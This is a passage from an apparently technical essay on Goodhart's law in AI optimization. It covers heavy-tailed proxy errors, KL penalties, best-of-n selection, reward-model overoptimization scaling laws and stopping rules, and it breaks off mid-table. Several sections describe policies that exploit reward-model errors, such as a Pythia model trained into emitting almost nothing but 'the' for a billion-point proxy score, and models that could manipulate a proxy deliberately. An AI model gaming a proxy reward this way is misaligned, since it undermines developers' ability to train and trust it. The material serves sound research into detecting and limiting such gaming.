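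Some of the theorems need a slightly stronger property. An error is subexponential if, for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. The factor is two because either error can be huge on its own, and pairs of moderately large errors add almost nothing to the probability. Normal errors are not subexponential. The sum of two is about 11,000 times as likely to exceed six standard deviations as a single error, because two moderate errors that add up to that much are far more common than one error that large. The usual heavy-tailed distributions, including power laws and the log-normal, are subexponential.

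### Selecting for ever higher scores

Thomas and Kwa (2023) asked in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* what happens to V when an agent selects for high U and the errors are independent of V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the full proofs. In their model, the agent draws at random from all the actions that score above a threshold t, which makes it a quantilizer whose q shrinks as t rises.

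Suppose first that the chances in the table fall to zero as x grows, as they do for normal errors. If V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected actions rises without limit. The proof compares actions worth less than c with actions worth more than c + 1, for any level c.

1. An action with V below c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold.
2. An action with V above c + 1 passes with any error above t − c − 1.
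3. As t grows, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − c − 1. The better actions therefore come to outnumber the worse ones by any factor you like.
4. This works for every c, so the average V eventually passes every level.

With normal errors and a threshold of 10, an action worth 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as an action worth 0. A high score is therefore strong evidence of a high V, even though it is also evidence of a large error. In the earlier example with normal errors, V averaged four-fifths of the score at every level. Strong selection therefore need not make the errors grow until they dwarf the goal, contrary to the common intuition described in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

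Now suppose the error is subexponential and V has a much lighter tail, meaning that P(V > t)/P(e > t) falls to zero faster than 1/tᵖ for some p above 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that as t grows, the average V of the selected actions returns to its average under γ. Among actions that pass a very high threshold, a huge V is much rarer than a huge error because V has the lighter tail. A fairly large V combined with a fairly large error is also rare because the error is subexponential. Almost every action that passes therefore has an ordinary V and a huge error.

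Among those actions, a higher V hardly helps. With power-law errors and a threshold of 1,000, an action with a true utility of 2 is only 0.6% more likely to pass than one with a true utility of 0, so the selected actions have nearly the same mix of true utilities as γ.

Selection can't push the average V below its starting point in this model, because when errors are independent of V, an action with a higher V is always at least as likely to pass. One reader of the 2023 post objected that "catastrophic" was a strange name for ending up where you began. Thomas and Kwa answered that they meant it as in "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while learning another. They added that alignment training has failed if it leaves a model no better than before.

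If V has the much heavier tail, average V grows without limit and the average error returns to its starting point. If V and the error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, an extreme score comes almost entirely from one of them, and each is equally likely to be the source. Small differences then matter a lot. With tails like exp(−√x), halving every true utility is enough to make error the source of all extreme scores in the limit.

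Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out the case where V is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Average V levels off, as it did in the earlier example with Laplace errors. If the error averages 0.05, V levels off at an average of about 0.95.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with V and the error e independent. In most simulations, the standard deviation was 2 for V and 1 for the error. With normal errors, V kept rising as n grew. In five of six combinations with log-normal or other heavy-tailed errors, V rose until n was around 100 or 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, where the tails of V and the error were more alike, the decline started only around 100,000. They also tried errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, and selection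 never clearly improved V.

### What a KL penalty assumes

Developers who train language models on human feedback don't usually select above a threshold. They train the model to maximize its average U minus β times its KL divergence from γ, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio r(a) under the agent's policy. A smaller β allows harder optimization. Solving for the best policy in the same way as for the squared-error rule gives

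p(a) = γ(a)·exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under γ. Each extra β of score makes an action about 2.7 times as likely, relative to γ.

This rule matches a limit on the average exponential of the error, as in the earlier table of penalties. To prove this, let M be the average of exp(e/β) under γ.

1. Rewritten as an average over the agent's policy, M is at least Σ p(a)·exp(e(a)/β − log r(a)).
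2. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. So log M is at least the agent's average error divided by β, minus the KL divergence.
3. Rearranging, the agent's average error is at most β·KL + β·log M.

So a KL penalty limits the damage if designers can bound M, which statisticians call an exponential moment. The proof works for any positive β, even one that differs from the penalty's. If errors under γ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of β gives a bound of σ√(2·KL). A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most 4.6, so the proxy overrates its actions by at most about 3σ on average. Designers who knew only that the root-mean-square error was σ would have to allow for an average overestimate of up to 10σ.

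This bound doesn't require the errors to be independent of V, but if they are, a stronger result holds. exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(e/β), and independence makes the second factor cancel out of the distribution of V. The agent therefore ends up with the same average V as if it had optimized V directly with the same β. It also selects for large errors, which adds to the KL divergence but doesn't reduce true utility. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way, proving that V rises without limit as the penalty weakens, if V is unbounded and both tails are light. The cancellation argument needs the averages of exp(V/β) and exp(e/β) to be finite for every β, which is true of normal distributions but not of exponential ones.

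### How heavy tails defeat the penalty

If the error is heavy-tailed, M is infinite for every β, so the bound sets no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the failure can occur by constructing policies with very high average scores and almost no KL divergence.

1. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room, without changing the proportions on either side.
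2. The scores above t contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the new average, and the rest contribute about what they did before. The average U therefore rises by at least about c.
3. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log[(c/t)/P(U > t)], which is less than (c/t)·log[1/P(U > t)].
4. With a heavy tail, log[1/P(U > t)] grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence falls to zero as t rises.

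The table works this out for c = 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | KL if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(U > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by about 15 in every row of the power-law column and by about 10 in the exponential column. The KL divergence this requires is almost zero with the power law but stays near 10 with the exponential tail. Since c can be any number, no KL penalty alone can bound the average of a heavy-tailed score.

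These policies don't benefit the designers. If V is light-tailed, the proof of the error bound also works with V in place of e, so average V must approach its average under γ as the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues don't assume independence for this result.

The construction proves that such policies exist, but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, so V could rise too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. Once the average score is large, an agent under such a limit could gain more by making its rare, overrated outputs even more extreme, and give up ordinary quality to stay within the limit.

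They tested this with Pythia 1B, a small open language model. They treated a reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the response contained the word "the". Training held the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and its proxy score passed a billion. They chose an artificial error for this test and note that clipping the scores would have prevented the result.

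In the idealized construction, the policy behaves like γ nearly all the time and rarely takes an action with an enormous score. Thomas Kwa first wrote in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) that observers might find it impossible to tell such a policy from the original model. A commenter replied that training would have to encounter some of these actions, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would be easy to spot as outliers. Kwa changed "impossible" to "difficult" but remained concerned about future training methods whose workings people can't observe.

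#### Changing the penalty or the score

A quantilizer caps the density ratio, which blocks this construction because it relies on very large ratios. At a threshold of 1,000 in the power-law column, for example, the policy makes high-scoring actions ten million times as likely as they are under γ.

Other penalties fall between KL and a cap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. As the order approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The family links the exponential rule, the squared-error rule and the quantilizer. The paper proves that if scores under γ have tails no heavier than exp(−xᶿ), up to scale, for some positive θ, then limiting the divergence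 at any order above 1 also limits how far the average score can rise. This result covers exp(−√x) but not power laws, though the squared-error bound still works for power-law errors with finite variance.

The theorem limits the rise in U but doesn't guarantee any rise in V. Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model on artificially heavy-tailed scores, with a second, stronger reward model standing in for true utility. The two scores moved together more closely with higher orders than with KL. However, they used the same penalty coefficient β for every order, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a larger penalty, which a larger β would also have provided.

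They made the scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to ten while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Squeezing the scores into a bounded range instead gives them light tails, and the construction no longer works. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the scores can create a new error, since an agent that trades shares for a clipped reward has no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

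Squeezing the scores can't help an agent that uses only their ranks, because the top 1% contains the same actions before and after, with the same average V. The tail of U matters to a KL-penalized agent because that agent responds to the size of a score. How well an agent does when it picks by rank depends on whether the top-ranked actions got there through V or through error.

Another approach is to build a proxy that rarely overrates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but that with a deliberately pessimistic reward model, the policy trained without the penalty did better. This fits the error bound, since a penalty that guards against overrating is less needed when the proxy rarely overrates.

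### When the error depends on true utility

Light-tailed errors guarantee that V keeps rising if they are independent of V, but not if they merely average zero at every level of V. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. Otherwise the error is zero.

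Actions with a score of 2 have an average true utility V of about 0.9, since many of them really have a V of 2. But actions with a score of 5 average only about 0.3, because a V of 5 is so rare that nearly all of them are mediocre actions with large errors. At still higher scores the average slowly rises again, because actions near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. The paper gives the limit as 0, but by the same reasoning it is 1. Both values are far below what V could be. A KL-penalized agent approaches the same limit as its penalty weakens.

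If every action's error had a variance of 4, whatever its V, actions with a score of 5 would be worth 1 on average, those with a score of 20 would be worth 4, and the average would keep rising with the score without limit. So removing the errors from the best and worst actions makes extreme selection worse. When errors are independent of V, the best actions reach the top partly because the proxy overrates them too. Thomas and Kwa discussed the example and concluded that light tails had been giving good results "for the wrong reason".

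When the error has heavy tails and depends on V, selection can be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, yet the average V of the selected actions falls without limit. As the threshold rises, more of the selected actions come from wherever the error's tail is heaviest, and in this case the tail is heavier where V is lower.

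*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) looks for cases where the independence assumption can be dropped. If V and the error are jointly normal, they can be correlated and V still rises without limit, provided V has the larger variance. The formula only requires U and V to be positively correlated, and the variance condition ensures this. The result does not cover the counterexample, because its V and error are not jointly normal.

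Their second case has an exponentially distributed V and a power-law error that tends to be larger when V is smaller. Selection then drives V to its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a very low V. Among actions whose error is at least ten times the smallest possible error, V averages 0.01 if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², but 0.001 if it falls as 1/x³. An agent that knows the tails of two proxies' errors, but not how those errors relate to V, can therefore misjudge which proxy is better.

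True utility and error are probably normally dependent, as extremal Goodhart effects suggest. A critic of the 2023 post gave the example of an expert who judges research proposals well until one contains skilful manipulation, which causes an error nothing like independent noise. Thomas and Kwa expected true utility and error to both vary more among complicated plans, which have larger effects and are harder to judge. They also mentioned a favourable kind of dependence, where some very good plans are easier to check, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

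### What the reward models showed

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read). They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences that the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat generated.

Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for generated text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included one outlier, but a standard estimate based on the largest values was consistent with a light tail. The researchers gave more weight to the generated text because a chatbot is a much more realistic base distribution than random tokens.

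Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own text, and the chatbot would almost never have produced it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. That is a very small gain for so large a divergence. If the scores had a heavy tail, a policy could have gained much more with very little divergence.

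These results are good evidence that the two models' scores have no obvious heavy tail, but the tests could easily have missed rare extreme scores. If one response in 100,000 had a wildly inflated score, a sample of 16,000 would miss all such responses about 85% of the time. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured U rather than the error e. A light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed error, but in unusual cases heavy tails in V and e can cancel out.

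The measurements also don't show whether the errors are independent of true utility, and there is indirect evidence that they aren't. Kwa and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with small reward models, true utility fell under strong optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They think the most likely explanation is that the features that produce large errors in a reward model also make responses worse.

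More recently, Zhang and colleagues remarked that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. Kwa expected heavy tails to be more common when rewards depend on outcomes in the wider world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that they arise in systems that change their own environment, and illustrate this with a simulated recommender. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the recommender shows, but the proxy assumes that this drift is much slower than it is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and true utility had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true utility of only 986, while the highest true utility of any version was 56,539.

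### How selective an agent can be

If designers have good reason to think that errors are light-tailed and independent of V, the 99th-percentile action is a reasonable choice. The 99.9th-percentile action is usually better, and randomizing does not help. With exponential errors, choosing an even higher percentile may not help, but it does no harm.

If the errors are independent but have much heavier tails than V, the agent should stop at a more moderate percentile. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for choosing it, assuming that V is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that errors follow a power law. When errors are small, average V peaks when the selected fraction roughly equals the error's standard deviation. They estimate this from the correlation ρ between U and V as √(1/ρ² − 1). They conclude that with a correlation of 0.9, nobody should be more selective than the top 49%, and that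 selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Those limits are too strict. The formula gives the error's standard deviation as a multiple of V's, and an evenly spread V has a standard deviation of 0.29 on this scale, not 1. With this correction, a correlation of 0.9 allows selection down to roughly the top 14%, and the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.9994, which is still demanding for any real proxy.

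The rule also depends heavily on V having a maximum. In Kwa and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed errors, U and V had a correlation of about 0.89, yet V usually kept rising until the agent was choosing the best of 100 or 1,000 actions. V had no upper limit in these simulations, so a high score could still come from an exceptionally good action. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found an even larger difference when V had a power-law tail lighter than the error's. Harder selection became harmful only when the agent was choosing around the best one in four million actions. With an evenly spread V and errors of the same relative size, the corrected rule would put that point near one in 900.

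So designers can't tell whether the 99th percentile is too high unless they know how large the errors are compared with V and how often exceptionally good actions occur, even if they already know that the errors are independent and heavy-tailed. The delivery firm, for example, must ask whether any route could really save three hours. If none could, most of that score comes from error, and the firm should look lower down the ranking.

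If the errors depend on V, no condition on their tails is enough to make an extreme percentile safe. Thomas and Kwa advised that anyone who plans to select strongly on an imperfect evaluation should have a justification, such as light-tailed errors or a reason why dependence helps in their case. A commenter who found independence implausible replied that, in practice, designers therefore need an account of how the errors relate to true utility. The firm could start by checking whether its errors are larger on mediocre plans than on good ones, though its records cover only the kinds of plan that its dispatchers draw up.

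## Measuring where the proxy stops helping

Designers who can't say how their proxy's errors relate to true utility may still be able to measure what happens as the agent selects harder for a high proxy score. The delivery firm can't observe V for every plan, but it could drive a few hundred plans and work out how much time each one actually saved. If it did this at several levels of selectivity, it could see where true utility starts to fall and have the program stop there.

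### Best-of-n as a percentile rule

Researchers often use best-of-n for such measurements because n alone controls how hard the agent selects. Let u be an action's percentile by proxy score, written as a fraction, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 for draws from γ. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the percentile of the highest-scoring draw has density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

- The winner's average percentile is n/(n + 1). The best of 99 draws is therefore at the 99th percentile on average.
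- The density ratio is also n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence from γ is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is lower than this if γ gives some actions a sizeable probability, because the same action can then be drawn more than once. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore cites the formula as an upper bound.

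The best of 99 draws can rank above or below the 99th percentile. It falls below the 97th percentile about 5% of the time and in the top 0.1% about 9% of the time. If the faulty actions are in the top 0.1%, best-of-99 can therefore select one, while always taking the 99th-percentile action avoids them.

### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true utility changes as selection on a proxy gets stronger. Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true utility. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, tracked both scores, and found that the gold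 score rose at first and later fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from γ. The gain in gold score over γ fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the proxy, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000 well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

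The best-of-n peak takes three steps to find.

1. The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β.
2. The gain at that point is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the position of the peak.)
3. To convert d into n, solve log n − (n − 1)/n = d².

Suppose α and β have the invented values 1 and 0.25, with gains measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, n is about 147, and the winner's average percentile is 99.3.

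| n | Average percentile | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 96 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 147 | 99.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,400 | 99.93 | 0.94 | −0.62 |
| 22,000 | 99.995 | 0.75 | −1.50 |

The peak is so flat that any n between 25 and 1,400 gets at least 94% of the possible gain. But if β is twice as large as estimated, an agent that draws 147 samples gains nothing, and it should have stopped at about six. A designer who is unsure of β should choose an n well below the estimated peak, which gives up little of the gain and guards against the much larger loss that stopping late can cause.

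For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues warn that this curve probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit measured with one method can't be used for the other. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, but the researchers thought this result might depend on their training settings.

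If V and the error were independent and normal, the gold score would have kept rising. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, because optimization moved the responses away from those the proxy had learned from. The tail conditions described earlier could also explain the decline, and the curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

### What later measurements added

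Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They used GPT-4's judgements of which response was better as a stand-in for true quality. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the resulting win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for a bias towards long responses did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

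Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that. But they found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their model assumes that true utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and two limits apply.

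1. An agent with a KL divergence of at most K can gain at most σ√(2K). The proof is the same as for the earlier bound on normally distributed errors.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent has learned nothing about any others. It therefore can't beat the best of 2M random draws, which limits its gain to roughly σ√(2 log 2M).

If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by only about 37%. The model implies that K should grow roughly with log M, so for best-of-n, n should grow roughly as M raised to a power between 1/2 and 1.

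They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing the best n up to 8,192 for each proxy. The highest true score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. This fitted far better than M or √M, but for the smallest proxy its fit was indistinguishable from that of log M.

Their theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why true utility falls. The proxy in their proof is the average true utility given the data, and maximizing it never lowers true utility on average, as with the conditional-expectation rule. The decline comes from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

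### Finding the turning point from true scores

If true utility has only one peak, designers can search for it efficiently. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim that true utility has at most one turning point under broad conditions, so it would rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The conditions are that true utility is bounded and that a higher setting, such as a larger n, always shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way. Best-of-n meets the second condition automatically.

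The theorem is too strong as stated. Let v(u) be the average true utility of actions at proxy percentile u. Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ over selected actions is n/(n + k). Suppose v(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and never negative. The agent's average true utility is then 0.53 when n is 3, falls to 0.31 when n is 54, and then climbs towards 0.5. The error in the proof is that it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

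If v(u) rises to one peak and then falls, the agent's average true utility also has at most one peak as n changes. This is because the average can't cross any given level more often than v(u) does, and a curve with one peak crosses each level at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. The condition fails for "Goodhart's rollercoaster", where v(u) repeatedly falls and recovers.

#### How HedgeTune works

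HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, needs a sample of actions with both proxy and true scores.

1. Rank the sampled actions by proxy score and convert each score to a percentile.
2. Use the true scores to estimate v(u).
3. Find the n at which the agent's average true utility has zero slope. For best-of-n, this means solving ∫ v(u)·(1 + n log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.
4. Round n to a whole number.

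If there are several turning points, this equation has several solutions, and one of them may be a low point. In the example above, the solutions are near 3 and 54, and 54 is the worst choice in the region. Designers can avoid choosing a low point by plotting the average for every n from the same data.

They can also use the data to choose a percentile directly. Suppose v(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, so the proxy is reliable except near the top. The agent's average is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which is highest when n is 10.

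| Rule | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 0.49 |
| The 99th-percentile action | 0.62 |
| Best of 10 | 0.82 |
| A random draw from the top 10% | 0.85 |
| The fifth-best of 100 | 0.92 |
| The 95.5th-percentile action | 0.94 |

No random choice among percentiles can beat the percentile where v(u) is highest. So designers who know v(u) well enough to tune best-of-n can usually do better by drawing more samples and taking the one at the best rank. The main advantage of best-of-n is that it saves computation, since it needs only ten samples here. It also depends less on the estimate of v(u) at any one percentile.

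#### The results and the true scores they needed

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made true utility fall as the proxy score rose among the highest-scoring responses. Even when these were only 5% of the total, a tuned rule got about 10% more true utility than best-of-n once n reached about 50. This shows that the method works when the proxy fails in a known way.

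In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning n found the peak when true utility rose and then fell, but when the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was to ignore it.

The evaluation covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, so it needed about ten million true scores. A larger reward model can supply that many, but people can't. The researchers say HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration, and suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If only comparisons are available, they suggest trying several settings and keeping the best.

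### Sampling with a temperature

Soft best-of-n also draws n actions from γ, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(U/T), where T is the temperature. At a very high temperature, all n are equally likely and the agent imitates γ. At a temperature near zero, the rule becomes best-of-n. With a moderate temperature and very many samples, it approaches the exponential rule that a KL penalty produces.

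Aminian and colleagues analyse this rule after converting both U and V to percentiles. They prove that if the agent scores actions by V, its KL divergence from γ is at most log[n/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−1/T))]. The same argument works for U. This bound never exceeds 1/T, however large n is, so drawing more samples can't push the agent arbitrarily far from γ.

They also bound the agent's regret, meaning how far its average true utility falls short of the best possible. Let C_U be one divided by the probability that γ gives to the actions with the highest proxy score, and let C_V be the same for true utility. The regret is at most

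√ε_T·(√C_U + √C_V) + T·log C_V + a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Here ε_T is T times the logarithm of the average of exp(e²/T) under γ. It is close to the average squared error when the temperature T is high, and approaches the largest squared error as T approaches zero. Raising the temperature therefore makes rare large errors count for less, but the agent also makes less use of a good score. The bound for best-of-n uses the largest squared error and drops the middle term.

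Suppose γ produces the best action by each measure 1% of the time, and U is off by 0.04 for one action in a hundred and exact for the rest. With many samples, the regret bound is 0.80 for best-of-n and 0.13 for a temperature of 0.01. If the errors are 0.4 instead, the bounds rise to 8 and about 6.8, which are useless because regret can't exceed 1. The bounds are therefore a reason to smooth when errors are small and rare, but they give no guidance on the large errors that worry designers most.

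Aminian and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the loss from best-of-n. Even with a perfect proxy, the loss is at least the gap between the best and second-best actions multiplied by the probability that all n draws miss the best one.

In the main experiment, a language model with a billion parameters answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and another language model judged how harmless the answers were. With a strong reward model as proxy, best-of-n improved steadily up to 256 samples. With a weak one, it got worse at large n, and a suitable temperature reduced the decline. All scores with the weak proxy were between about 0.48 and 0.52, so smoothing prevented only a small loss. Choosing the temperature, like choosing n, takes some knowledge of V.

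### Stopping by angle

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs no true scores during training, but designers must know a limit on how much the proxy and true reward disagree.

Like the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, the rule uses occupancy measures (how often a policy reaches each situation and action). A policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. One can therefore picture each policy as a point and each reward as an arrow, where policies further in the arrow's direction earn more of that reward. The disagreement between two rewards is the angle between their arrows, after removing any part of the arrows that no policy can affect.

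The possible occupancy measures form a region with flat sides. Inside the region, moving in the proxy's direction raises true reward as long as the angle between the two is below 90°. When the policy reaches a side, it can only keep raising the proxy by turning and moving along that side, and the new direction may lower true reward. Garrabrant's circle, where V falls back to zero as U reaches its maximum, has a similar explanation.

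Suppose true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, and training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

1. The angle between the policy's direction and true reward is at most θ plus the angle between the direction and the proxy.
2. A step can't lower true reward if this total is at most 90°. The step is therefore safe if its direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy.
3. If the direction is further away than that, at least one true reward within θ would fall.
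4. The region has no dents, so the angle between the policy's direction and the proxy never shrinks during training. The agent can stop at the first unsafe step without missing a safe one later.

To apply the rule, the agent checks whether the proxy gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow.

For example, suppose training takes three steps of equal length. The first points straight along the proxy, the second points 50° away from it to follow a side, and the third points 70° away from it. If θ is 30°, the agent may move at up to 60° from the proxy, so it stops after the second step.

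| Direction of true reward | Gain from step 1 | Gain from step 2 | Gain from step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° from the proxy, on the side of the turn | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Same as the proxy | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 30° from the proxy, on the other side | 0.87 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

Stopping avoids a loss of 0.17 in the worst case. But it gives up 0.34 if the proxy is exactly right, and 0.77, or 30% of the total gain available on this path, if true reward lies on the side of the turn. With a θ of 45°, the agent would stop after the first step and give up still more. The rule guarantees that true reward never falls during training, but it gives up possible gains even when the proxy is good.

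A limit on the angle is also hard to estimate. For two lists of scores with averages of zero, the cosine of the angle is their correlation, so an angle of 30° corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. But Laidlaw and colleagues weighted their correlation by how often γ reaches each situation, while rare situations have much more influence on the angle. The firm's records could therefore show a high correlation even if plans that no dispatcher draws up made the angle large.

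### How far a measurement can be trusted

Random sampling yields few true scores for plans with high proxy scores, which are the plans the agent is most likely to choose. If the firm measures V for 1,000 plans drawn from γ, about ten are in the top 1% by proxy score and about one is in the top 0.1%. An agent that takes the plan with the highest proxy score out of 147 picks from the top 1% about 77% of the time, so most of its choices fall in a range where the firm has measured only about ten plans.

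The firm can do better by measuring the plans that the agent selects. The program can cheaply score thousands of plans by the proxy, and the firm can pay to measure only the winners. It could start with a small n and raise it until the winners' average V stops improving. In the earlier example, distinguishing the peak from n = 25 or n = 1,400 would take about 2,200 measured winners at each setting, if V varies by one standard deviation among them. The firm doesn't need that precision, because those settings are almost as good as the peak.

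This approach is safe only if measuring an action does no harm. A judge can read a language model's response before anyone acts on it, but the firm learns what the mountain road is like by sending a van over it. Rare disasters are also still easy to miss, as they were in the firm's audit of 100 plans.

Gao and colleagues discuss collecting new human judgements during training to retrain the proxy. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, their formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They left testing it to future work.

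It's also unclear how well a turning point carries over to other conditions. In the 2022 experiments, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but the peak moved when the proxy's size or training data changed. The models Gao and colleagues studied were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so they expected their curves to fail for models that could.

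The turning point can differ between prompts even with the same model and proxy. One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the selected answer was "a sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the selected answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was about a pothole and scored 0.55. Stopping at the first decline would have missed the highest gold score on this question, although the curve averaged over many questions was smooth.

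The riddle also shows a weakness in the measurements, because the gold model scored the pothole higher than the usual answer, the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments capture only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want. A turning point measured this way may therefore come too late, because the agent can keep gaining gold score after true utility has started to fall.

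## A set of candidate goals

Designers who have few true scores and can't say how large the proxy's error is may still be able to list the goals they might have meant, or they may know what kind of thing the proxy leaves out. Gillen's scheme built a set of possible goals from a learned score and a test of its reliability. Designers can also write the list themselves, infer it from how they chose the proxy, or train several models and treat each one as a candidate.

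### Two rules for choosing

Suppose the delivery firm is sure that one of three goals is correct. The first counts only minutes saved, as the proxy does. The second also subtracts a penalty for danger to drivers, and the third subtracts one for broken parcels. The program has four plans to choose from.

| Plan | Time only (the proxy) | Time and safety | Time and parcels | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
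| A | 90 | −60 | 30 | −60 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 55 |
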